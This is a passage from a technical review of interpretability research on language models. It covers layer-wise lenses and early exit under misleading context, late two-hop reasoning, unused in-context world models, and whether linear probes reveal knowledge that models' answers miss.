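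They then set parts of the late layers to zero. The table gives average accuracy, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Labels in the examples | Full network | Late attention heads removed | Late MLP layers removed | All late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | False | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | False | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
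| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | False | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.2% |

In GPT-J, removing just the late attention heads helps as much as removing the late layers entirely, which makes sense because only attention can carry labels from the examples to the answer. The effect is smaller in GPT2-XL, and in GPT-NeoX no change with false labels exceeds the standard error. Even without its late layers, GPT-J does 16 points worse after false labels than after correct ones. More than half of the damage therefore remains, so the false labels already affect the answer in the early layers.

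To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored each one by its attention to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text, minus its average attention to the labels of other classes. They picked the five highest-scoring heads on a toy task of sorting words into sports, animals and plants. Zeroing those five heads shrank the gap between false and correct prompts by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets, with little loss on correct prompts. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the selected heads raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, while random heads had no such effect. The researchers note that zeroing a head can also disturb the network in other ways, but the heads' direct effect on the logits also supports the explanation that they are responsible.

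This kind of copying is an error only by the test's standard. Training to predict the next word rewards it, because a pattern that has held forty times in a text usually continues. To test whether the early layers have no better answer and are just slower to learn the new code, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". With false examples, the early layers then did no better than chance, though they had beaten it with the original words. The early answer must therefore draw on what the label words mean, and the copied pattern outweighs it in later layers.

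### Stopping early when the context misleads

Belrose and colleagues later used their tuned lens to find the same pattern in other models. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, reproduced it in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and used it to build a safeguard. Their system answers at the first layer where the most probable label reaches a confidence threshold. If no layer reaches it, the system discards the examples and gives the model's answer to the question alone. On most datasets, the system outperformed the full model on false examples at some thresholds while losing at most 5% of the accuracy gained from correct ones.

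To choose a threshold, the researchers use a set of labelled prompts and the loss

ℓ_c = ℓ(answer with context, early exit) − ℓ(answer without context, full network)

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The result is 1 if the context turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. A statistical test then selects a threshold that should keep the average below a chosen tolerance on new prompts of the same kind. An earlier method counted every negative loss as zero, so it could not give credit for helpful context. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss to (ℓ_c + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 as the test requires. This permits earlier exits and makes the system more than 50% faster than previous approaches.

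The guarantee limits only the average loss, so a threshold can meet it even if some prompts reduce accuracy. If half of the prompts raise accuracy by 20 points and the other half lower it by 24, the average loss is 2 points, which is within a tolerance of 5. The method's success also does not show how often an inner layer had the right answer, because the fallback comes from a separate run on a different prompt.

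### Are 91% of errors recoverable?

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a much larger claim for early exit in *RAEE*. They report that when RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, gives a wrong answer, intermediate layers could correct it in 90.66% of cases "if we can exit properly". This figure counts an error as correctable if any layer gives the right label, so it assumes the layer is chosen with hindsight.

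Six of the eight tasks have only two possible answers, and the network has 24 layers. Suppose each layer keeps the previous layer's answer 80% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Neighbouring layers then disagree 10% of the time. If the final answer is wrong, the chance that all 23 earlier layers were also wrong is 0.9^23, or about 9%. The other 91% of errors would count as correctable, even though no layer contained any information about the right answer. Real layers do contain some, but the reported figure doesn't measure how much.

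RAEE chooses a layer without knowing the label. It finds the 12 most similar training examples, looks up which layers classified them correctly, and exits at the layer with the most support. On the seven tasks scored by accuracy, this raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 70.4%, or about 23% fewer errors overall. On customer reviews, however, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%.

Some of this gain may come from the training labels rather than the layers. Suppose one layer classifies nearly every sentence as subjective. It will have been right about the subjective training examples, so RAEE sends a new sentence that resembles them to that layer, which labels it subjective too. RAEE would then be classifying by similarity to labelled examples, regardless of what the layer had computed. This might explain the results on classifying sentences as subjective or objective, where RoBERTa-Large, Llama 3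 8B and Gemma 7B all scored close to 50% on their own but between 84% and 90% with RAEE.

### A middle step that comes too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge entity. A model that answers immediately has to do both steps in one pass through its layers. Different layers can retrieve different facts, so if the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that could retrieve his spouse, it can fail even though it stores both facts.

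In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this failure in six Llama and Pythia models, which newer models have since overtaken. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and discarded those that a model could answer with the first entity or the first relation missing, since these didn't require reasoning through the bridge. To study failures, they kept questions where the model got each step right on its own but got the combined question wrong.

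Patchscopes, the method used to read the models' activations, copies an activation into a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the activation encodes. This prompt lists descriptions of a country, an actor and a company, then ends with a placeholder, and the copied activation replaces the placeholder. If the model then describes John Lennon, the activation encodes him.

This method recovered the bridge at the last word of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. In the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers, the bridge first appeared at layers 5 to 12 on average. When the model answered correctly, the final answer appeared at the end of the question at layers 14 to 17. This order is consistent with a two-step computation.

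Evidence that failures involve a late bridge is weaker. Biran and colleagues report that the bridge generally appears later when the model is wrong, but it appears later in only four of the six models, by 0.2 to 3 layers, and slightly earlier in the other two.

A more direct test is back-patching. The researchers run the model on a question and save the activation at a deep layer. They then rerun the question and insert the saved activation into an earlier layer at the same position, which gives the model more layers to process it. The table gives the share of failed questions that this corrected.

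| Model | Patched at the end of the first step | Patched at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 63.2% | 61.8% |

A question counts as corrected if back-patching between any pair of layers produces the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, and one with 80 has 3,160, so the hindsight problem arises again, though less severely because the answer is one name among many. Trying random changes of the same size at the same pairs of layers would show how many corrections depend on the deeper activation. Back-patching also "kept" all the originally correct answers, but an answer counted as kept if it stayed correct for just one pair.

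The location of the successful layer pairs is better evidence. At the end of the question, back-patching in Llama 2 13B worked best when it moved an activation from a deep layer to an early one, as expected if the model had run out of layers. Biran and colleagues do not present back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

### Answers that appear before the middle step

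*Hopping Too Late* predicts that the bridge appears before the answer that depends on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with up to four steps, again using Patchscopes. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable in Llama 3 8B, for questions the model answered correctly.

| Steps in the question | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last word |
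|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

For two-step questions, the order is as expected, but for four-step questions the answer appears before even the first bridge. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The effect is weaker in their other model, GPT-J. Its final answer never appears before the first bridge appears at the subject, but at the last word of three- and four-step questions, the answer appears before any of the bridges.

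One proposal is that early layers recall many related facts at once, guided by the wording of the whole question, and attention in deeper layers then extracts the answer. A model can fail because the early recall is too weak or because the later extraction does not favour the right entity. When Llama 3 8B and GPT-J failed a question although they could recall each fact separately, the entities from later steps were harder to read from the early layers. On this account, many failures occur because the model never retrieves the later facts strongly enough, rather than because it leaves a finished result unused.

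Back-patching cannot be used to distinguish between the two accounts, because it should work under either one. Liu and colleagues interpret it as restoring the early recall of later facts. Their results do not contradict the two-step order for two-hop questions, where they found no inversion.

An answer that appears very early may also be a guess from the question's wording. Liu and colleagues used only questions for which the model knew every separate fact, but it might still have been able to answer some of them with part of the chain missing. They also replaced single activations with ones from a run in which noise had disrupted the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few words lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing them at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, replacing them at the last words had much less effect than at the subject. Llama 3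 8B, which showed the clearest inversion, therefore seems to depend less on the early answer.

### A layout that the model cannot apply

Two-hop questions draw on facts from training. Lepori and colleagues instead taught models something new in the prompt and tested whether they could use it. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words in a hidden grid and gave the model a random walk through it, a long list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. They also arranged words in a line and listed pairs of neighbours in the prompt. They tested OLMo-2-13B and three versions of Google's Gemma 3.

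Two measures show whether the activations come to reflect the layout. Normalised Dirichlet energy compares the distances between neighbours with the distances between all words:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where *h_i* is the average activation for word *i*, and *A_ij* is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 if not. The other measure, distance correlation, is the correlation between the distance separating two words' activations and the number of steps between them in the layout.

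If three words in a line have single-number activations of 0, 1 and 2, in order, the energy is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33, and the correlation is 1. If the activations are 0, 2 and 1, the energy is 0.83 and the correlation is −0.5. As the walk grew longer, energy generally fell and correlation rose, so the activations increasingly matched the hidden layout.

The researchers then asked for a valid next word in two ways. In the first, the walk was the beginning of the model's own reply, which it only had to continue. In the second, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting markers and the start of the reply came before the answer. Models reliably gave a neighbouring word in the first case but struggled in the second, and longer walks did not help. The layout was just as clear in the activations in the second case, if anything slightly clearer.

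A harder task, adaptive world modelling, adds a rule. After the walk, the model sees examples of the rule, such as words paired with the word two rows below, and must apply it to a new word. The open models did badly in most versions. Their best results were about 40%, on the four-by-four grid with rules of one or two steps down. This is little evidence that they used the grid, because simpler strategies give 33%. For a one-step rule, the model can name any neighbour seen in the walk. For a two-step rule, only eight pairs are possible and six are in the prompt, so the model can guess among the three words that appear in neither the examples nor the question, one of which is the answer.

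When the prompt instead stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid, so an inability to learn the rule cannot explain all the failures. Activations of the same words also matched the layout less well in the examples than in the walk. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that the layout does not carry over from the walk to the examples, where the task requires it.

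Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. They infer this from the models' poor performance while the layout is readable, and did not test it by removing or patching the layout. The two distance measures could also overstate what the models have computed. If each word's activation keeps a trace of the word before it, the activations of neighbouring words will become similar without any further map of the grid. That would be enough for a model to continue a walk but not to apply a rule about rows.

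The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, four reasoning models from 2025 that write out long chains of thought before answering. Some did fairly well at applying rules to words in a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates, so their difficulty was in recovering or using the layout. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually but not always mentioned a grid of the right size.

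### Information inside and outside a shared workspace

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a way to find information that a model can apply to many tasks. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in an activation would, on average, alter the final activations at the same position and all later ones:

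J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The average covers 1,000 varied prompts. The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and applies the model's readout:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

This would be the logit lens if *J_ℓ* left every activation unchanged. Averaging over contexts and later positions makes it show words the model is disposed to use at some point, not just the next word. Only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at any moment, and the researchers use the name J-space for the activations that such small combinations can form. Two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study write that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

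In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language and "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello" in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. So the J-space controlled the answers to questions about the language, while the continuation must have relied on information elsewhere in the activations.

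Information outside the J-space can still affect a model's output. Language models count the characters in a line because this helps them predict where the line ends. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the count normally stays outside the J-space but enters it when a task explicitly requires the count. Removing the strongest J-space content left the model fluent but impaired its performance on tasks that required flexible reasoning.

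The study does not show that everything outside the J-space is unavailable for reasoning. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues say it only approximates the underlying structure. A grid of 25 words would be hard to express as a single vocabulary item. The lens also selects directions by their effect on future words, so it is less surprising that changing them alters what the model reports. Their effect on unspoken intermediate steps is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

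### Writing as a second pass

Within one pass, a transformer's computation runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so if a result forms at layer 20 of 32, only the last 12 layers can build on it. Once the model writes the result down, the words become input at the first layer, and all 32 layers can use them to produce the next word. Back-patching has a similar effect because it moves the activation itself to an earlier layer, but unlike writing, it requires someone to choose the two layers.

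In the Lennon example, a model that first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" then only has to complete "The spouse of John Lennon is". Biran and colleagues studied only failures in which the model could complete both sentences separately, so writing the middle step should correct many of them. They expect chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps, to be far more effective than back-patching. Liu and colleagues also expect it to help, because the written step makes the later facts easier to recall.

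Writing down an intermediate result helps less when the result does not fit into a few words. An activation has thousands of numbers, while each written word conveys only one choice from the vocabulary. To transfer a hidden grid, a model would have to write down the position of every word, which requires reading the layout from its own activations. The Gemini models scored high when the coordinates were stated, so a complete written layout would be enough for them.

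A written step can also introduce an error that the model then treats as input. When Lepori and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning, its performance on the grid and line tasks usually fell. But Gemini 2.5 Flash often did much better with its reasoning switched off, especially at naming a valid next word on a line. The researchers speculate that without written reasoning, Flash had to rely on the layout in its activations, which was more accurate than what it wrote.

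## Whether language models know more than they answer

Several research groups claim that a language model's activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than its replies do, a difference researchers call hidden knowledge. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to detect false statements, and Burns and colleagues used unlabeled data to find directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. Orgad and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that a model sometimes encodes the right answer while writing a wrong one.

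Sorting single statements into true and false from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model knows more than it answers, because an activation may show that an answer is doubtful without containing any information about the right answer.

### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid this problem by comparing candidate answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some method of scoring answers, as

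K = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

where *S* is the score, *a* a right answer to question *q*, *ã* a wrong one, and Ω the set of all such pairs. *K* is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

External scorers use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal scorer is a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe's average *K* is clearly higher than that of every external scorer.

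The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions that asked for a spouse, a manufacturer, a record label or an author. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and a language model judged which were right. If the reference answer was not among the 1,000, the researchers added it. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model answered correctly.

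The table shows Gemma's scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
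| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. But it scores both below 0.5, so a classifier using the probe with the usual cut-off would reject all six candidates.

The probe had a higher average *K* than the best external scorer in all twelve combinations of model and question type. The average relative advantage was 40% (for example, a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70). The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external scorer, which means the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

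### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of a model's answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never wrote the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. A random ranking would match that rate only if there were about five wrong candidates per question, and 1,000 attempts at a hard question probably produce many more. A stricter definition, which also requires the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%, covers 7.2% of the questions.

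The probe can improve a model's accuracy only when the correct answer is among the model's samples. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues manually added the missing reference answers, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on correct answers that the models did not generate.

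### A verdict lost at the threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most hidden knowledge is already present in the output logits. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

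A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for logical structures absent from its training data. The margin, which is the model's logit for YES minus its logit for NO, separated them with an AUC of 0.89 without any training. But the margin was positive for every conclusion, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES.

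Subtracting a constant from the margin corrects much of this. Villuri and colleagues chose the constant using 29 of their 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well, but it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as subtracting a constant. It moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same.

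| Measure | 0.6B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In the larger models, the margin was almost as good as the probe. The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

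The threshold also depends on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The 0.6B model's margin was already 2.6 standard deviations too high before instruction tuning, so preference training did not create the problem.

The probe's AUC overstates how well the model checks the logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe could still identify the invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.82, because many of them sounded implausible on their own. Some invalid conclusions only swapped the roles of two participants, which is hard to detect without the premises. For these, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the model compares at least some conclusions with the premises.

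### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than chance. Suppose a model judges two valid and two invalid conclusions and answers YES to all four because every margin is positive.

| Regime | Margins, valid | Margins, invalid | Probe scores, valid | Probe scores, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | 5, 4 | 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 |
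| Concealed | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Absent | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |

Moving the threshold from 0 to 3.5 makes all of the miscalibrated model's answers correct. No threshold helps the concealed model, because its margins are the same for valid and invalid conclusions. However, a probe can still recover from its activations whether a conclusion is valid. In the absent case, a linear probe does no better than the margin.

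Real models can combine these regimes. Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, but the probe's AUC is 0.08 higher than the margin's, so a small part of the verdict is concealed.

The proportions were different on a second task, in which the model had to check an ant's final position after a series of moves on a grid. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. With two or three moves, the margin had 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The probe then beat guessing by more than twice as much as the margin did, so by this rough measure most of the decodable verdict was missing from the margin. The claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits therefore fits the logic task much better than this one.

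Another failure fits none of the three regimes. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse. Moving the threshold cannot correct that, because the model has linked the verdict to the wrong letter.

### How much the visible answer reveals

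Most claims about hidden knowledge come from experiments in which the model writes its own answer. Villuri and colleagues also tested this setting by asking models to write a logical conclusion. They compared probes with a baseline that used ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness.

When answers were graded by keyword matching, the baseline had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two stronger language models graded them instead, the baseline was 12 to 13 points better than the probe on the 4B model's answers. Wrong answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could recognise without looking at activations.

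Although the activations may have contained more information about correctness, this shows that a probe can succeed in such an experiment by detecting a feature of the text. The yes-or-no task avoids that problem because every answer has the same form.

### What remains of the 40% gap

A badly placed threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. *K* depends only on the order of the candidates' scores for each question, and adding the same constant to all of those scores does not change their order.

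Gekhman and colleagues also compared their probe with P(True), a score based on the output logits. P(True) is similar to the YES-minus-NO margin, since both measure how strongly the model's output favors accepting a proposed answer. The probe outperformed P(True) by an average of 40%, a much larger advantage than the probes had over the margin in the logic task.

A more serious concern is that right answers may differ from wrong ones in their text. Comparing answers to the same question prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising easy questions, but it could still succeed by recognising these differences. In the Volvo example, choosing answers that share a word with the question would also score 8/8. One example does not show that such rules work in general. But the probe learned from labelled answers to the same four types of question, while the external scorers had no training. A classifier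 trained on the same labels but given only the text would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from the model's activations. Villuri and colleagues note that earlier studies did not include such a control.

The experiments in both studies do not fill this gap, because they tested verification of logic and grid positions, not recall of facts. They also did not look for answers that a model never writes. Both studies used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and in the logic task the probe's advantage almost disappeared as model size increased. It is unknown whether the same happens with factual knowledge.

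### Questions about cause and effect

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports that probes were about 50 percentage points more accurate than models' answers on causal questions. The main test has 80 questions whose prompts contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, linear probes were right at least 97% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time.

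Miscalibration could explain some of these results. Two of the models answered Yes to every question, and two others did so more than 90% of the time. The AUC of the Yes-minus-No logit would show whether the logit tended to be higher when Yes was correct, but Ding and Zhang do not report it. The threshold seems less likely to be at fault in other models, which gave both answers regularly. Qwen2.5-7B answered Yes to 70% of the questions and Qwen2.5-32B to 19%, and both were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

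It is also unclear what the probe detects. Ding and Zhang paired each question with a version that swapped cause and effect, and they acknowledge that the label for causal direction partly overlaps with the question's format. When they trained a probe on one wording and tested it on another, its accuracy averaged only 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a separate set of questions with stricter controls, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's written answers were both right every time. The best evidence that a probe reads causal direction therefore comes from questions on which it did no better than the model's written answers.

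The form of the answer made a large difference to accuracy. On the questions that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time with a plain yes-or-no question and 99% of the time when it chose between two causal directions labelled A and B. But in the version for which Ding and Zhang report the models' probabilities, A was always the right option, so a model that always chose A would score 100%. Qwen2.5-7B does not prefer A in every format, since it chose A in only about 38% of cases when A meant yes and B meant no. Swapping the two causal directions would be a simple way to test whether it prefers A in this one.

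Ding and Zhang also tried activation patching on 42 questions Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. They replaced the activation at the last position with one from a common-sense question the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 for a random activation. But they patched the last layer, which is followed by little except the readout, so the patched model mostly repeats its answer to the common-sense question. The result does not show that the model had the right answer to the original question.

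### Clinical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on clinical triage, the task of identifying patients who need urgent care. They gave it 400 short cases, of which doctors had classified 144 as hazards and 256 as benign. A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUC of 98.2%, but the model's written replies flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. They call this a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action.

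The subtraction mixes two different quantities. An AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked, while the 45.1% is a hit rate, the share of hazards flagged at one threshold. A hit rate doesn't count false alarms, so a model could reach 100% by flagging every patient.

For a yes-or-no answer, the AUC is the average of the hit rate and the share of benign cases that the model leaves unflagged. That share was 84.4%, so the AUC of the model's replies was about 0.65, compared with 0.98 for the probe. The probe's accuracy was 96% and the model's was 70%. The gap is large on both measures, at about 33 points in AUC and 26 in accuracy.

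Some of the apparent gap between what the model knows and what it answers comes from how the researchers scored its replies. Their program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved version of the program raised the model's measured hit rate to 72.9%.

The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases for the study, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would have an AUC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 80%, higher than the model's own. The probe did better than that, so it detected more than the source. But it already had an AUC of 0.96 at layer 0, so most of the information it needed was readable before the model had done much computation.

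### Attempts to correct the triage errors

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using the internal signal to improve answers. They tested the first on Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and the other three on Qwen2.5-7B. The second method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which should be active at once. The last two shifted the activation in the direction that separates detected from missed hazards.

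| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising hazard features in a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
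| Push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept intervention worked no better than switching off random concepts. Changing the sparse autoencoder's features had no effect on the results, and neither did changing random features. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change, but the intervention may instead have been too weak.

The strongest push worked best, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers did not have time to test a random direction at that strength. At half the strength, a random direction corrected three misses and lost nine detections, so the chosen direction probably has a specific effect.

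These counts cover only the hazards. A push that made the model flag every patient would correct all the misses and lose no detections, so the effect of a push on the 256 benign cases matters as much. Under the improved reading of the replies, the model also detected about 40 more hazards than under the original reading, which suggests that around half of the 79 hazards counted as missed were not misses. The study shows that these methods did not reliably correct the model, but it gives a poor estimate of how many errors they could correct.

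The four methods did not include a threshold correction like the one Villuri and colleagues used. Free-text advice has no single logit to adjust, but a prompt that required a yes or no answer would provide one.

### Consequences for capability tests

A low score on a yes-or-no test can mean that a model cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or that its threshold for saying yes is in the wrong place. Testers who can see the logits can report the usual accuracy, the accuracy with a fitted threshold, and the AUC of the margin between the yes and no logits. Testers without logits can vary the wording and add worked examples.

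When the 0.6B model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, its accuracy on the logic task rose to 90%, compared with 81% from the threshold correction. The reasoning probably added new computation, so neither the model's immediate answers nor its logits showed everything it could do.

A high probe score is weaker evidence of a capability than a correct answer, because users do not benefit from information that stays in the activations. The effort needed to bring the information out also matters. Any user can include four worked examples in a prompt, whereas a probe requires labelled data and access to the activations.

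Testers can also find unused knowledge by asking more questions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models choose between two candidates, then answer separate questions about the facts that decide the choice. One version of Claude answered both factual questions correctly in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors. Some of the correct factual answers may have been lucky guesses, but the model seems to have had the necessary facts for many of its wrong choices.

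### Probes as error detectors

Even if a probe cannot correct a model, it might warn users about wrong answers. The 4B model in the logic task made 82 errors. A probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them, but it was wrong in 30 cases where the model was right. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore raise accuracy only from 93.2% to 95.0%. Checking the 82 cases (52 plus 30) where the two disagreed would be more useful, because reviewing that 7% of the answers would find 63% of the model's errors.

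Probes do less well as general detectors of wrong answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved on features of the prompt by about 3 percentage points or less in predicting whether an answer was correct, a difference within the noise. The improvement was larger, 7.4 points, in predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), linear probes on Mistral 7B detected unsupported statements with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57. The paper's method, which does not use the model's activations, reached 0.77 to 0.83.

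One reason may be that the activations contain no sign of the error. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites Chi and colleagues, who found that a model's internal states look the same when it recalls a false fact as when it recalls a true one. It also cites Xiao and colleagues, whose predictors, trained on the past answers of several models, did about as well as probes trained on a particular model. A question that one model gets wrong is often hard for others too, so much of a detector's success can come from recognising hard questions.

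In some tests, activations do improve on predictions made from the text alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that features of the visible output predicted correctness about as well as activations did across different questions, but that activations still helped to distinguish a right from a wrong answer to the same question. This supports Gekhman and colleagues' decision to compare answers to the same question. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify what a request requires of a model, using 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text classifiers, though recognising what a request requires is a different task from detecting a wrong answer.

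A detector's usefulness also depends on how common errors or hazards are. In the triage study, hazards made up 66% of the cases written by a doctor but only 6% of the real messages. Suppose a probe catches 95% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of benign messages. Among 1,000 real messages, it would flag 57 of the 60 hazards and 47 of the 940 benign messages, so almost half of its warnings would be false.

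## Vision-language models and agents that do not act on what they represent

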